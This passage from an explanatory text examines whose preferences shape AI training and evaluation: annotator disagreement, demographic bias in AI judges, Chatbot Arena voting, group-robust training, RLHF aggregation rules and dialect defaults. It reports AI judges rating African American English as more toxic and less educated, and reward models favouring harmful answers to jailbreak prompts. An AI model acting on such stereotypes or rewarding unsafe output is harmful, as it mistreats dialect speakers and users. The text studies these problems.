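In *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues compared existing labels with the views of a wider group. They took 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset about whether behavior is socially acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. Over more than a year, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries contributed 16,299 judgments. Santy and colleagues averaged each volunteer group's ratings of each item and calculated how closely these averages correlated with the dataset's labels.

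Social Chemistry's labels matched people from English-speaking countries well (*r* = 0.76) and people from the countries the study calls "African Islamic" less well (0.54). But the groups were of very different sizes. The English-speaking group supplied 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per item, while the African Islamic group supplied 316, or about one per item. An average of 28 ratings contains much less random variation than a single rating, so it correlates more strongly with the labels even when the two groups hold the same views. If *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings of the same item by people in one group, the expected result is

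*r* = *r*\* × √(*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

where *n* is the number of ratings per item and *r*\* is the correlation the group would have with unlimited ratings. Agreement in the English-speaking group was about 0.5. Using this for *ρ*, a group with exactly the same views but one rating per item would score about 0.55, almost the same as the African Islamic group's result. That comparison is therefore weak evidence of a difference in values.

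Group size doesn't explain everything. People from the Baltic countries supplied only 140 ratings but scored 0.73. On the same assumptions, non-native speakers of English should have scored about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for native speakers, but they scored 0.62. A similar gap appeared for Dynahate. The labels seem to match native speakers' ratings better, though the study can't show how much of this comes from different values and how much from difficulty with the English text.

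In one part of Google's DICES dataset, every rater judged every conversation, which largely avoids the problem of unequal numbers of ratings. For this part, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After quality checks, each conversation had ratings from 104 Americans, whereas three to five raters is typical. A safety expert also labeled each conversation, and five others checked the label.

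The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts may have noticed risks that others missed, or they may have been applying company policy where ordinary users saw no danger. But some of the difference may come from the voting rule, under which a conversation counts as safe even if 40% of raters label it unsafe. For a product that millions of people use, a developer might reasonably want to investigate anything that a fifth of raters consider unsafe. DICES includes every rating, so its users can apply that lower threshold instead.

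### AI judges

Developers increasingly replace annotators with language models that label text or grade answers, as GPT-4.1 does for HealthBench. Using these models has not removed the bias against African American English (AAE). In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in Standard American English. Eighteen of the models were more likely to label the AAE text toxic, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were less likely to say that the AAE text came from an educated speaker, by an average of 68.8 points.

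Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying grammatical features from a list, so they may not read like what people write, and the toxicity test used only 20 pairs. But the comparison changes only the dialect, which the studies of real tweets could not do. In a separate test that varied only the names in biographies, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. AAE, by contrast, lowered hireability by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors most often check for and left the less visible one.

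In sensitive tasks, an AI judge's answers may also be closer to some people's than others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models with downloadable weights on how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. They compared each model's answers with the full spread of a group's ratings, because averages can conceal disagreement. In one example, two of four men chose the second point on a five-point scale of offensiveness and two chose the middle. Two of four women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average rating. The study's measure of similarity is

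*s* = 1 − ¼ × (sum of |*Pₖ* − *Qₖ*| for *k* = 1 to 4)

where *Pₖ* and *Qₖ* are the shares of each set of ratings at or below point *k*. For the men these shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and for the women 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so *s* is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Most models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, even though the prompt mentioned no group. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to shifting about 19% of the ratings by one point. Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no gap between men and women. The data contain only about six ratings per text, so a group's spread of ratings often reflects just one or two people. When the researchers evened out the numbers, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-trained models.

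Telling a model whose view to take can make its ratings match that group's less closely. When instruction-trained models were asked for a Black annotator's view, their match with Black annotators worsened by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black annotators rated texts as somewhat more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asking for a woman's view also raised the models' ratings, although women's own ratings were close to the average. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that certain groups take offense easily.

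Other evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that models' views of what is legally reasonable are consistently closer to those of some demographic groups than to those of others, though the differences are modest. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), different AI judges often reach opposite verdicts on the same input.

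In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test for deciding when an AI judge can stand in for a person. The test repeatedly replaces one of the human labels for each item with the model's label and measures how much agreement among the labels falls. With three labels per item, the largest acceptable fall is 0.1 × (1 − *R*), where *R* is the agreement among the humans. If *R* is 0.4, agreement may fall by 0.06. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations passed.

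A judge that passes overall may still be unable to stand in for a particular group. On DICES, GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with all raters together but failed with Latino raters alone. The models might misrepresent Latino raters' views, but the test is also stricter for this group. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with each other more than other groups did, and the test allows a smaller fall when *R* is higher.

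### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no reference answers. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, using a model in which the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes. Such votes can also become a training signal, since developers can train models to produce the answers people prefer.

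Arena gives each model a single rating, which assumes that one ranking can serve all voters, so it matters who votes. Zahra and colleagues, who also audited SimpleQA, found that 458 of 600 sampled Arena conversations (76.3%) were in English, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena measures what English-speaking early adopters prefer.

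The comparison supports conclusions only about the language of early users' prompts, not about the preferences behind today's rankings. The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection that includes chats with a single model as well as Arena comparisons, and it contains no votes. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that newer data would be better.

The language of a prompt is also a poor guide to who wrote it. A programmer in Jakarta may write in English because the models of 2023 handled it better, or because the question is about code. The figures for internet users add up to 100%, so they must count each person under only one language, and an Indonesian who also uses English probably isn't counted as an English user. Some of the gap between 76.3% and 25.9% therefore comes from comparing the language people chose for a task with the one language a statistician assigned to them.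 The source of the 25.9% is also unclear, because Zahra and colleagues credit the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but include no work by it in their reference list.

The audit shows that these users rarely tested models in Arabic or Hindi, so votes from a similar mix would be weak evidence of how good the models are in those languages. The mix can change the ranking only if preferences differ between languages. Suppose votes on English prompts favor model A by 60 to 40 and votes on other prompts favor model B by 70 to 30. Model A then wins with 53% of the vote if 76% of prompts are in English, but loses with 38% if only 26% are. If both sets of votes favor model A, it wins with any mix. Arena has published separate rankings for several languages, and comparing them is a more direct way to check whether preferences differ.

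### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to publish every annotator's label, as DICES does, with whatever background information the annotators agree to share. This takes little extra work if the labels already exist. Other researchers can then choose a different voting rule or compare groups of annotators, though detailed profiles can make individual annotators easier to identify.

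Developers can also train a model on the split itself. For post 1 in the example, the target would be 60% toxic instead of simply "toxic", and the loss for a predicted probability *p* would be

loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The model then learns that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), whose work Aroyo and colleagues cite, instead trained one network to predict each annotator's label separately.

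Even if a model predicts everyone's view perfectly, the platform must still decide whether to remove the post. Jury learning (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, *Jury Learning*, 2022) makes that choice explicit by having the operator specify a jury, for example 12 people of whom eight speak the dialect. The system draws matching annotators from its data, predicts how each would label the post, and combines their predicted votes. It repeats this with many juries to get a stable verdict. If the annotators are typical of their groups, the example jury would find post 1 acceptable by eight votes to four.

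When content moderation practitioners chose their own juries, the results differed from a standard classifier's in 14% of cases. This shows that the jury's composition matters in practice, but not that the new decisions were better. A model also only predicts how each juror would judge, and its predictions may be poor for groups with few annotators in the data. Someone still has to decide who belongs on the jury, although others can now see and challenge that decision.

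Some researchers have collected people's preferences between chatbot answers along with information about the people themselves. PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the backgrounds and stated values of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Researchers can therefore use it to check, for example, whether older and younger people prefer different models, which they can't do with Arena's anonymous votes. But its conversations are almost entirely in English, and it has too few participants to represent most of the countries separately.

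Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, in several languages. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. People can't show that they wanted something else if every answer they can choose reflects similar values, so the researchers had a model write deliberately different answers. They still decided which differences to offer, whereas in some projects the affected communities write the criteria themselves.

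### Telling error from difference

A common objection to all these methods is that they preserve mistakes along with sincere disagreement. People misread questions, click the wrong button or rush through the work for the money, and a dataset that treats every label as a perspective would include the resulting errors.

Researchers usually begin by looking for careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This probably removed much error, but someone who sincerely considers all 350 conversations safe would also give them all the same label. The checks also changed the make-up of the group, removing 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters. More of the men may have rushed, but a dataset's makers should report such effects, because quality checks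 also determine whose views stay in the data.

Researchers can also check by asking the same person again after some time. If annotators often contradict their earlier answers, much of the disagreement between them is probably noise. Another check is to provide missing information, as in the experiment with dialect labels. People who change their minds once they understand a phrase had probably misunderstood it.

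Patterns across many items also help distinguish random disagreement from differences between groups. In the example, three annotators said "toxic" and two said "acceptable", and those two were the only speakers of the dialect. There are ten ways to choose two people from five, so if the dissenting labels had fallen at random, they would have matched the dialect speakers one time in ten, and a single post therefore proves little. If the same split appeared on eight of ten such posts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But with only two dialect speakers, the cause could still be something else they share, such as having misread the instructions, so researchers need more people from each group.

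A consistent pattern in annotators' disagreement shows that it isn't random, but not that every view deserves equal weight. The annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, for example, consistently rated anti-Black posts as less racist. A platform might rely on AAE speakers to judge whether an AAE greeting is an insult, because they know how people use it. It might still give little weight to people who deny that racism exists when it decides whether a post is racist. The platform has to justify both decisions with reasons that aren't in the labels, such as who understands the language and who would suffer from a mistake.

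## How average losses and average scores favor the largest group

Even when every label is correct, a model can serve some people much better than others. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss and compare finished models by their average scores. In both averages, a group counts in proportion to its share of the examples.

### One answer for two groups

If the training data contain *G* groups, the average loss is

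*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*_G*L*_G

where each *p* is a group's share of the examples and each *L* on the right is the mean loss on that group's examples. Suppose group 1 supplies 90% of the examples and group 2 supplies 10%. A change that lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 then counts as an improvement as long as it raises group 2's loss by less than 0.09.

These shares may have little to do with what people need. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) deals with patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Each group's share depends on how often doctors ordered its combination of tests during data collection, and it may change as medical practice changes.

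Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a small example that makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose a system has to give everyone the same number, and 90% of users need −1 while 10% need +1. The best answer depends on what the developers minimize:

| What training minimizes | Answer | Loss for the 90% | Loss for the 10% | Average loss |
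|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Average absolute error | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The worse-served group's squared error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Squared error weights large errors much more heavily than small ones, so the minority still moves the answer slightly away from −1. With absolute error, the minority has no influence. Each step toward +1 reduces the error for ten people in a hundred and increases it by the same amount for each of the other ninety, so the answer stays at −1, as it would even if the minority were 49%.

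Minimizing the worst-group loss gives 0, which is equally wrong for everyone. Compared with −0.8, this lowers each minority user's loss by 2.24 and raises each majority user's loss by 0.96. Across 100 users, the minority's total loss falls by 22.4 and the majority's rises by 86.4. Someone who wants the lowest total loss would reject this change, while someone who gives priority to the worst off would accept it.

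The conflict exists only because both groups get the same answer. If the system could identify which users need +1, it could give everyone the right number, and all three rules would give the same result. A language model can often do this, since a question in Icelandic shows that the answer should be in Icelandic. Average-loss training therefore does the most harm where the input doesn't show what a person needs, or where the data contain too few examples for the model to learn the difference.

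### When badly served users leave

The shares can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service whose developers regularly retrain its model on data from current users. In each round, some users leave because of errors and new ones arrive:

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 new users per round, and the fraction who leave equals the group's error rate. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users, although equal numbers of people try the service. Retraining then gives the second group a third of the weight. If this changes the error rates to 9% and 25%, the second group shrinks to 4,000 users, or about 26% of the total.

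A model can come to favor one group even if the groups start out equal. If equal numbers of people need the answers −1 and +1, minimizing squared error gives 0, which is equally far from both. But if users stay with probability *e*^(−loss), a small chance imbalance grows by about 10% per round, because the answer moves toward the larger group and more of the smaller group leaves. With absolute error, the answer jumps to −1 as soon as the group that needs −1 has one more user than the other. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started with the same size and similar accuracy, but almost everyone in one group had left after 500 rounds.

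These results show how the loop could work, but not how common it is. It requires that people leave because of errors, that they have another product to switch to, and that developers train on their own users' data. A chatbot trained mostly on web text depends less on who used last year's version. The loop is more plausible for products such as autocomplete or speech recognition, which can learn from the people who keep using them.

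### Training for the worst-served group

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Instead of minimizing the loss on the training data as they are, developers minimize it on the least favorable mix of examples within a certain distance of those data. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful because online services often lack this information. It works as follows:

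1. The developers decide how small a group they want to protect, for example 10% of users.
2. They use this share to set how far the imagined mix may differ from the real one. With a measure of distance called the chi-square divergence, the limit is (1/0.1 − 1)², or 81. Any group with at least 10% of the data then falls within the limit, so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss.
3. They choose a threshold *η* and ignore every example with a loss below it. For the others, they square the amount by which the loss exceeds *η*, and train the model to minimize the average of these squares.
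4. They repeat this with different thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest upper limit on the worst-case loss.

With absolute error as the loss, the answer in the example with −1 and +1 is −0.8 at a threshold of 0, −0.4 at 0.5, and −0.04 at 0.95. Raising the threshold makes training concentrate on the people with the largest errors, which moves the answer toward the minority.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete for tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. They trained two simple models on each of five mixes of the dialects, one with average loss and one with DRO. Each model predicts a word from the one before it. A thousand online workers then each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of the ten resulting systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using the system.

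The researchers used these answers to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink. In the minority group, which was assigned AAE tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other group. Participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not fully match what users wanted.

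This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers assigned the dialects, so someone retyping AAE tweets did not necessarily speak AAE. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the systems handled the text than of how AAE speakers would react to them. The researchers also did not observe anyone leaving a real service.

When developers know which group each example belongs to, they can use a more direct version, group DRO. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and uses the weights when it updates the model. This lowers the loss for the worst-performing group.

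### Memorization, bad data and leveling down

Group DRO can fail to improve on average-loss training in large neural networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a large network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network fit the training pictures almost perfectly, so the loss was close to zero for every group and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. On new pictures, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with both methods.

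The method worked much better when the researchers kept the network from memorizing, for example by ending the training early. They also tried simply showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group. After they had tuned each method, the results on three datasets were as follows, in percent:

| Dataset and task | Average accuracy, average-loss training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, equal numbers | Worst group, group DRO |
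|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: telling water birds from land birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA: recognizing blond hair | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO improved accuracy for the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On two of the datasets, the simpler method achieved most of the gain. But these groups are things like water birds photographed on land, which the networks misclassified because they had learned a misleading shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background. Everyone benefits when a model relies on the bird instead, so the results are weaker evidence about cases like −1 and +1, where people need different answers and improving the model for one group makes it worse for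 the other.

A model also learns less reliably about small groups because it has fewer examples of them, and no choice of weights can solve this. In the Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developers choose. The correction for a group of 100 is ten times as large as for a group of 10,000. With a suitable *C*, the correction raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. When *C* was too large, the model did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

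Developers often don't know the groups in their data, but they can sometimes infer them. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) clustered CelebA pictures that a trained network represented similarly, then gave more weight to small clusters with high losses. In predicting blond hair, accuracy for the worst group rose from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for group DRO, which used the true group labels.

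Bad data harm these methods more than they harm average-loss training, because a mistake in the data can look like a person whom the model serves badly. Suppose that 10 of 100 users need +1, and someone records one of them as needing +11. The answer with the lowest average squared error moves only from −0.8 to −0.7, but the answer with the lowest worst-group loss moves from 0 to 2. That is worse than 0 for all 90 majority users and no better for the other ten. An attacker could cause such errors deliberately. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data. They also consider their method unsuitable for decisions on loans or admissions, because the "groups" it protects may not match the people who have suffered discrimination.

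Another objection concerns leveling down, which means making groups more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 1 for two groups, and another has losses of 1 and 1. A rule requiring equal losses would select the second model, even though it is worse for the first group and no better for the second. Worst-group training could also select it, because the highest group loss is 1 in both models. Developers can avoid this by choosing the model with the lower average loss whenever the worst losses are equal.

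This answers the objection in its strict form, but worst-group training can still leave many people much worse off to make a few slightly better off. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that criticisms of Rawls, including the charge of extreme risk aversion, also apply to their approach, and they don't try to settle that debate. An intermediate threshold, such as the one that gives −0.4, would be a compromise.

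Some recent work applies these methods to language models but groups text instead of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by features such as gendered language or religious terms. A model that does well on sentences about religion may still serve religious people badly, so researchers who find gains on such groups still need to test the model with users.

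### How 60% of votes can become 100% of answers

Similar arithmetic applies when developers train a chatbot on people's preferences. Annotators choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula is the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with *e* in place of 10 and without the division by 400. If 60% prefer A, the reward gap that fits their votes is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If it does nothing but maximize reward, it gives answer A every time, because A's reward is higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same point with a split of 51% to 49%. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

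In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With perfect training, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B become

odds of A = original odds of A × (0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. The result depends heavily on *β* and on the original model:

| Original model's share of A | *β* | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
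| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |

The chatbot matches the annotators' split only in the first row. In the last row, it mostly gives the answer that the majority rejected, so this kind of training doesn't always favor the larger group. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two small language models, the original model often assigned almost all of the probability to one answer. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since longer texts tend to have much lower probabilities. If so, a chatbot may rarely give a minority's preferred answer simply because it is longer.

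Xiao and colleagues propose replacing most of this penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the ideal result matches the reward model's split. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the measured mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. But average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and the model became somewhat worse at predicting text by a standard measure. The mismatch is measured against the reward model, which may itself misrepresent people.

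Matching the split isn't always desirable either. If 60% of people want A and the chatbot always gives A, 60% get what they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time at random, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), though the minority gets its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. On a factual question, a chatbot clearly shouldn't give a wrong answer 40% of the time because 40% of annotators believed it. For matters of taste, asking the user would work better than either policy.

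### Borda count and the compromise answer

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two possible answers, a standard reward model trained on preferences ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by its average share of the vote against each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer its own score.

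Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the vote against either rival, so its average is 60%. Answer B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B wins even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. Averaging helps the minority here by choosing an answer that everyone ranks first or second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes the usual criticism that this tendency favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

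The result can change for reasons unrelated to what people want. If the candidates include four nearly identical versions of A, each version averages 54% and B only 52%, so A wins. This is a practical concern because language models easily produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The 60% could also get A chosen by falsely ranking B last.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. A beats two and B beats one, so A wins. Whether developers keep or discard annotators' disagreement can therefore determine which answer a chatbot learns to give. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that standard training does respect majorities if only one person labels each pair, though the "majority"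 is then just that person's choice.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that no method of preference training is value-neutral, because each one is implicitly a rule for making collective decisions. The examples support this, since Borda's rule and Copeland's rule give different answers from the same votes. They don't show that either rule is unjust, because that depends on what the answers are and how much people care about them.

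Votes don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, with mostly high-income users. When it asks whether to show information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, most users prefer other content, so it learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of usefulness when they see the information, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing it would raise average usefulness by 3.2 points, but users would vote 80 to 20 against it.

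In this case, averaging would have helped the minority if the developers had averaged benefits instead of votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that developers can't always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit, however many they collect. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong preferences, since people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

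### Alternatives to a single reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish them. One version of the method attributed only 53% of the variation in scores to the answers, compared with 77% to 89% when all the annotators had followed the same instructions, indicating that the combined data lacked relevant information.

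They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalizes answers that some annotators would strongly reject. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness dropped from 68.2% to 66.2%. Annotators in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, so the method has not yet been shown to protect groups of people with different needs.

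Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to preferences. They prove that the single reward model differs from the one that would suit a group by at least

*ε*(1 − *s*) / (4*D*)

where *s* is the group's share of the feedback, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum is nine times as large for a group with a 10% share as for one with 90%. In a small experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. Standard training produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

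Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to maximize the lowest group's reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) takes a similar approach without separate reward models and reports better results for the worst-performing groups.

But giving a small group more weight doesn't provide more data about it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up roughly 20% or more of the annotators. Below that share, the minority's reward model had too little data to be reliable.

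Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's choices to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own choices only to learn how it differs. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this improved the win rate by up to 20% over the earlier method. The approach should help most when groups share many preferences. If a minority wants something that nobody else wants, the method can learn little about it from other people's choices.

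Nash learning from human feedback uses no rewards. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority comparison. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. When people's choices closely follow their interests, this is about half the minimum for standard training. With the usual penalty for changing the original model, the distortion of standard training can be far higher, or even unlimited.

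These guarantees concern the average person, and a method can do well on average while ignoring a minority. In the example with three answers, a majority prefers A to each of the others, so Nash learning always gives A, the answer the 40% like least.

Collecting better feedback might help more than improving the formula. If each annotator compares only one pair, a population in which nobody cares much can look the same as one split between two groups with strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. Developers could then choose to maximize the average benefit or to prioritize the worst off. They can't do either reliably without knowing how much each group stands to gain or lose.

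### Averages on leaderboards

After training, average scores can hide the same differences. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's questions concern the majority and 5% concern a minority. One model scores 93% on the majority's questions and 50% on the minority's, and a second scores 90% on both. The first model's average is 0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 50, or 90.85%, so it ranks above the second. Choosing it gives the majority 3 more points of accuracy and the minority 40 fewer. With these scores, the first model has the higher average whenever the majority's questions make up more than about 93% of the test.

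The hair-color classifier that Seo and colleagues started from had an overall accuracy of 95.7%, but it was wrong more than half the time for the group it did worst on. Its accuracy was 80.4% when every group counted equally. Which figure matters depends on the target population.

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky make a broader criticism in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020). They use the economic concept of utility, which is how much something is worth to a particular person. Ranking models by accuracy implies that accuracy is the only source of utility, but users also pay for models and wait for their answers. A large, slow model can therefore rank first and be worth little to someone with an old laptop. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards also report figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time.

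Reporting scores by group would address the problem with the 95% majority, but only if the benchmark has enough questions for each group. In a test of 1,000 questions with those shares, the minority has 50. If a new version of a model gets 20 points worse on those 50, its average score falls by 1 point, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points on a score near 90%. The minority's score would show the drop, but with only 50 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The benchmark would need nearly 400 questions for the minority to bring that down to 5 points.

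## What a model assumes when the user states no background

People who ask a chatbot for advice, an opinion or a story rarely mention where they live or what they believe. The model still has to choose a spelling, a position (or a way of avoiding one) and the characters in the story. These choices show what training made most likely when the prompt gives no reason to choose otherwise.

### American English from training data to output

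Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced one such default through the whole process of building a language model. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as *color* and *colour*, and 275 use different words, such as *elevator* and *lift*. For each dataset, they calculated what share of the occurrences of either form were American.

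The study examined six pretraining corpora, the large text collections that models learn from first, and all six favored American forms. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%. The study also examined 21 public datasets for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. These datasets contained 28.9 million matches, of which 76.17% were American. OpenOrca alone supplied over a third of the matches, but all 21 datasets favored American forms.

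The counts don't depend on context, so *lift* counts as British even in "lift the box", and *program* counts as American even when a British programmer writes about software. Many British publishers also prefer *organize* to *organise*. Because there are errors in both directions, the consistent lean across 27 datasets is more convincing than any exact percentage.

Whether 76% is too much depends on what it is compared with. Nayeem and Rafiei tested the pretraining corpora against an even split. Most native speakers of English live in the United States, so an even split would under-represent Americans relative to their share of native speakers. But most people who use English live elsewhere, and many of them learned British conventions at school.

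The next stage is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings in the list and 2.77 for the British ones. The gap is wider where American and British English use different words, at 2.21 and 2.57. Eight of the nine tokenizers in the study used fewer tokens for American spellings, and the ninth showed no significant difference. British spellings are often longer, which probably explains part of this. Few words in an ordinary text differ, so British text needs only slightly more tokens overall. StableLM 2 is a British model, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does, because its developers built on the same token vocabulary.

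Nayeem and Rafiei also measured how well models predict the two forms. They used pairs of sentences with equal numbers of tokens, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". All ten models had a higher loss on the British version, by 0.19 to 0.42 per token. In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 makes the American version about 3.3 times as probable (*e*^1.2). That is close to the ratio of American to British spellings in web text, so models may largely be reproducing the proportions in their data. The gap was larger after post-training in all five model families, although the study can't show which part of post-training widened it. The sentences contain no other regional clue, so they don't show how well a model continues a text already in British English.

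Short answers may contain none of the listed words, so for generated text Nayeem and Rafiei developed a method that compares phrases:

1. Take every run of two to five words, leaving out runs that contain names or consist only of very common words.
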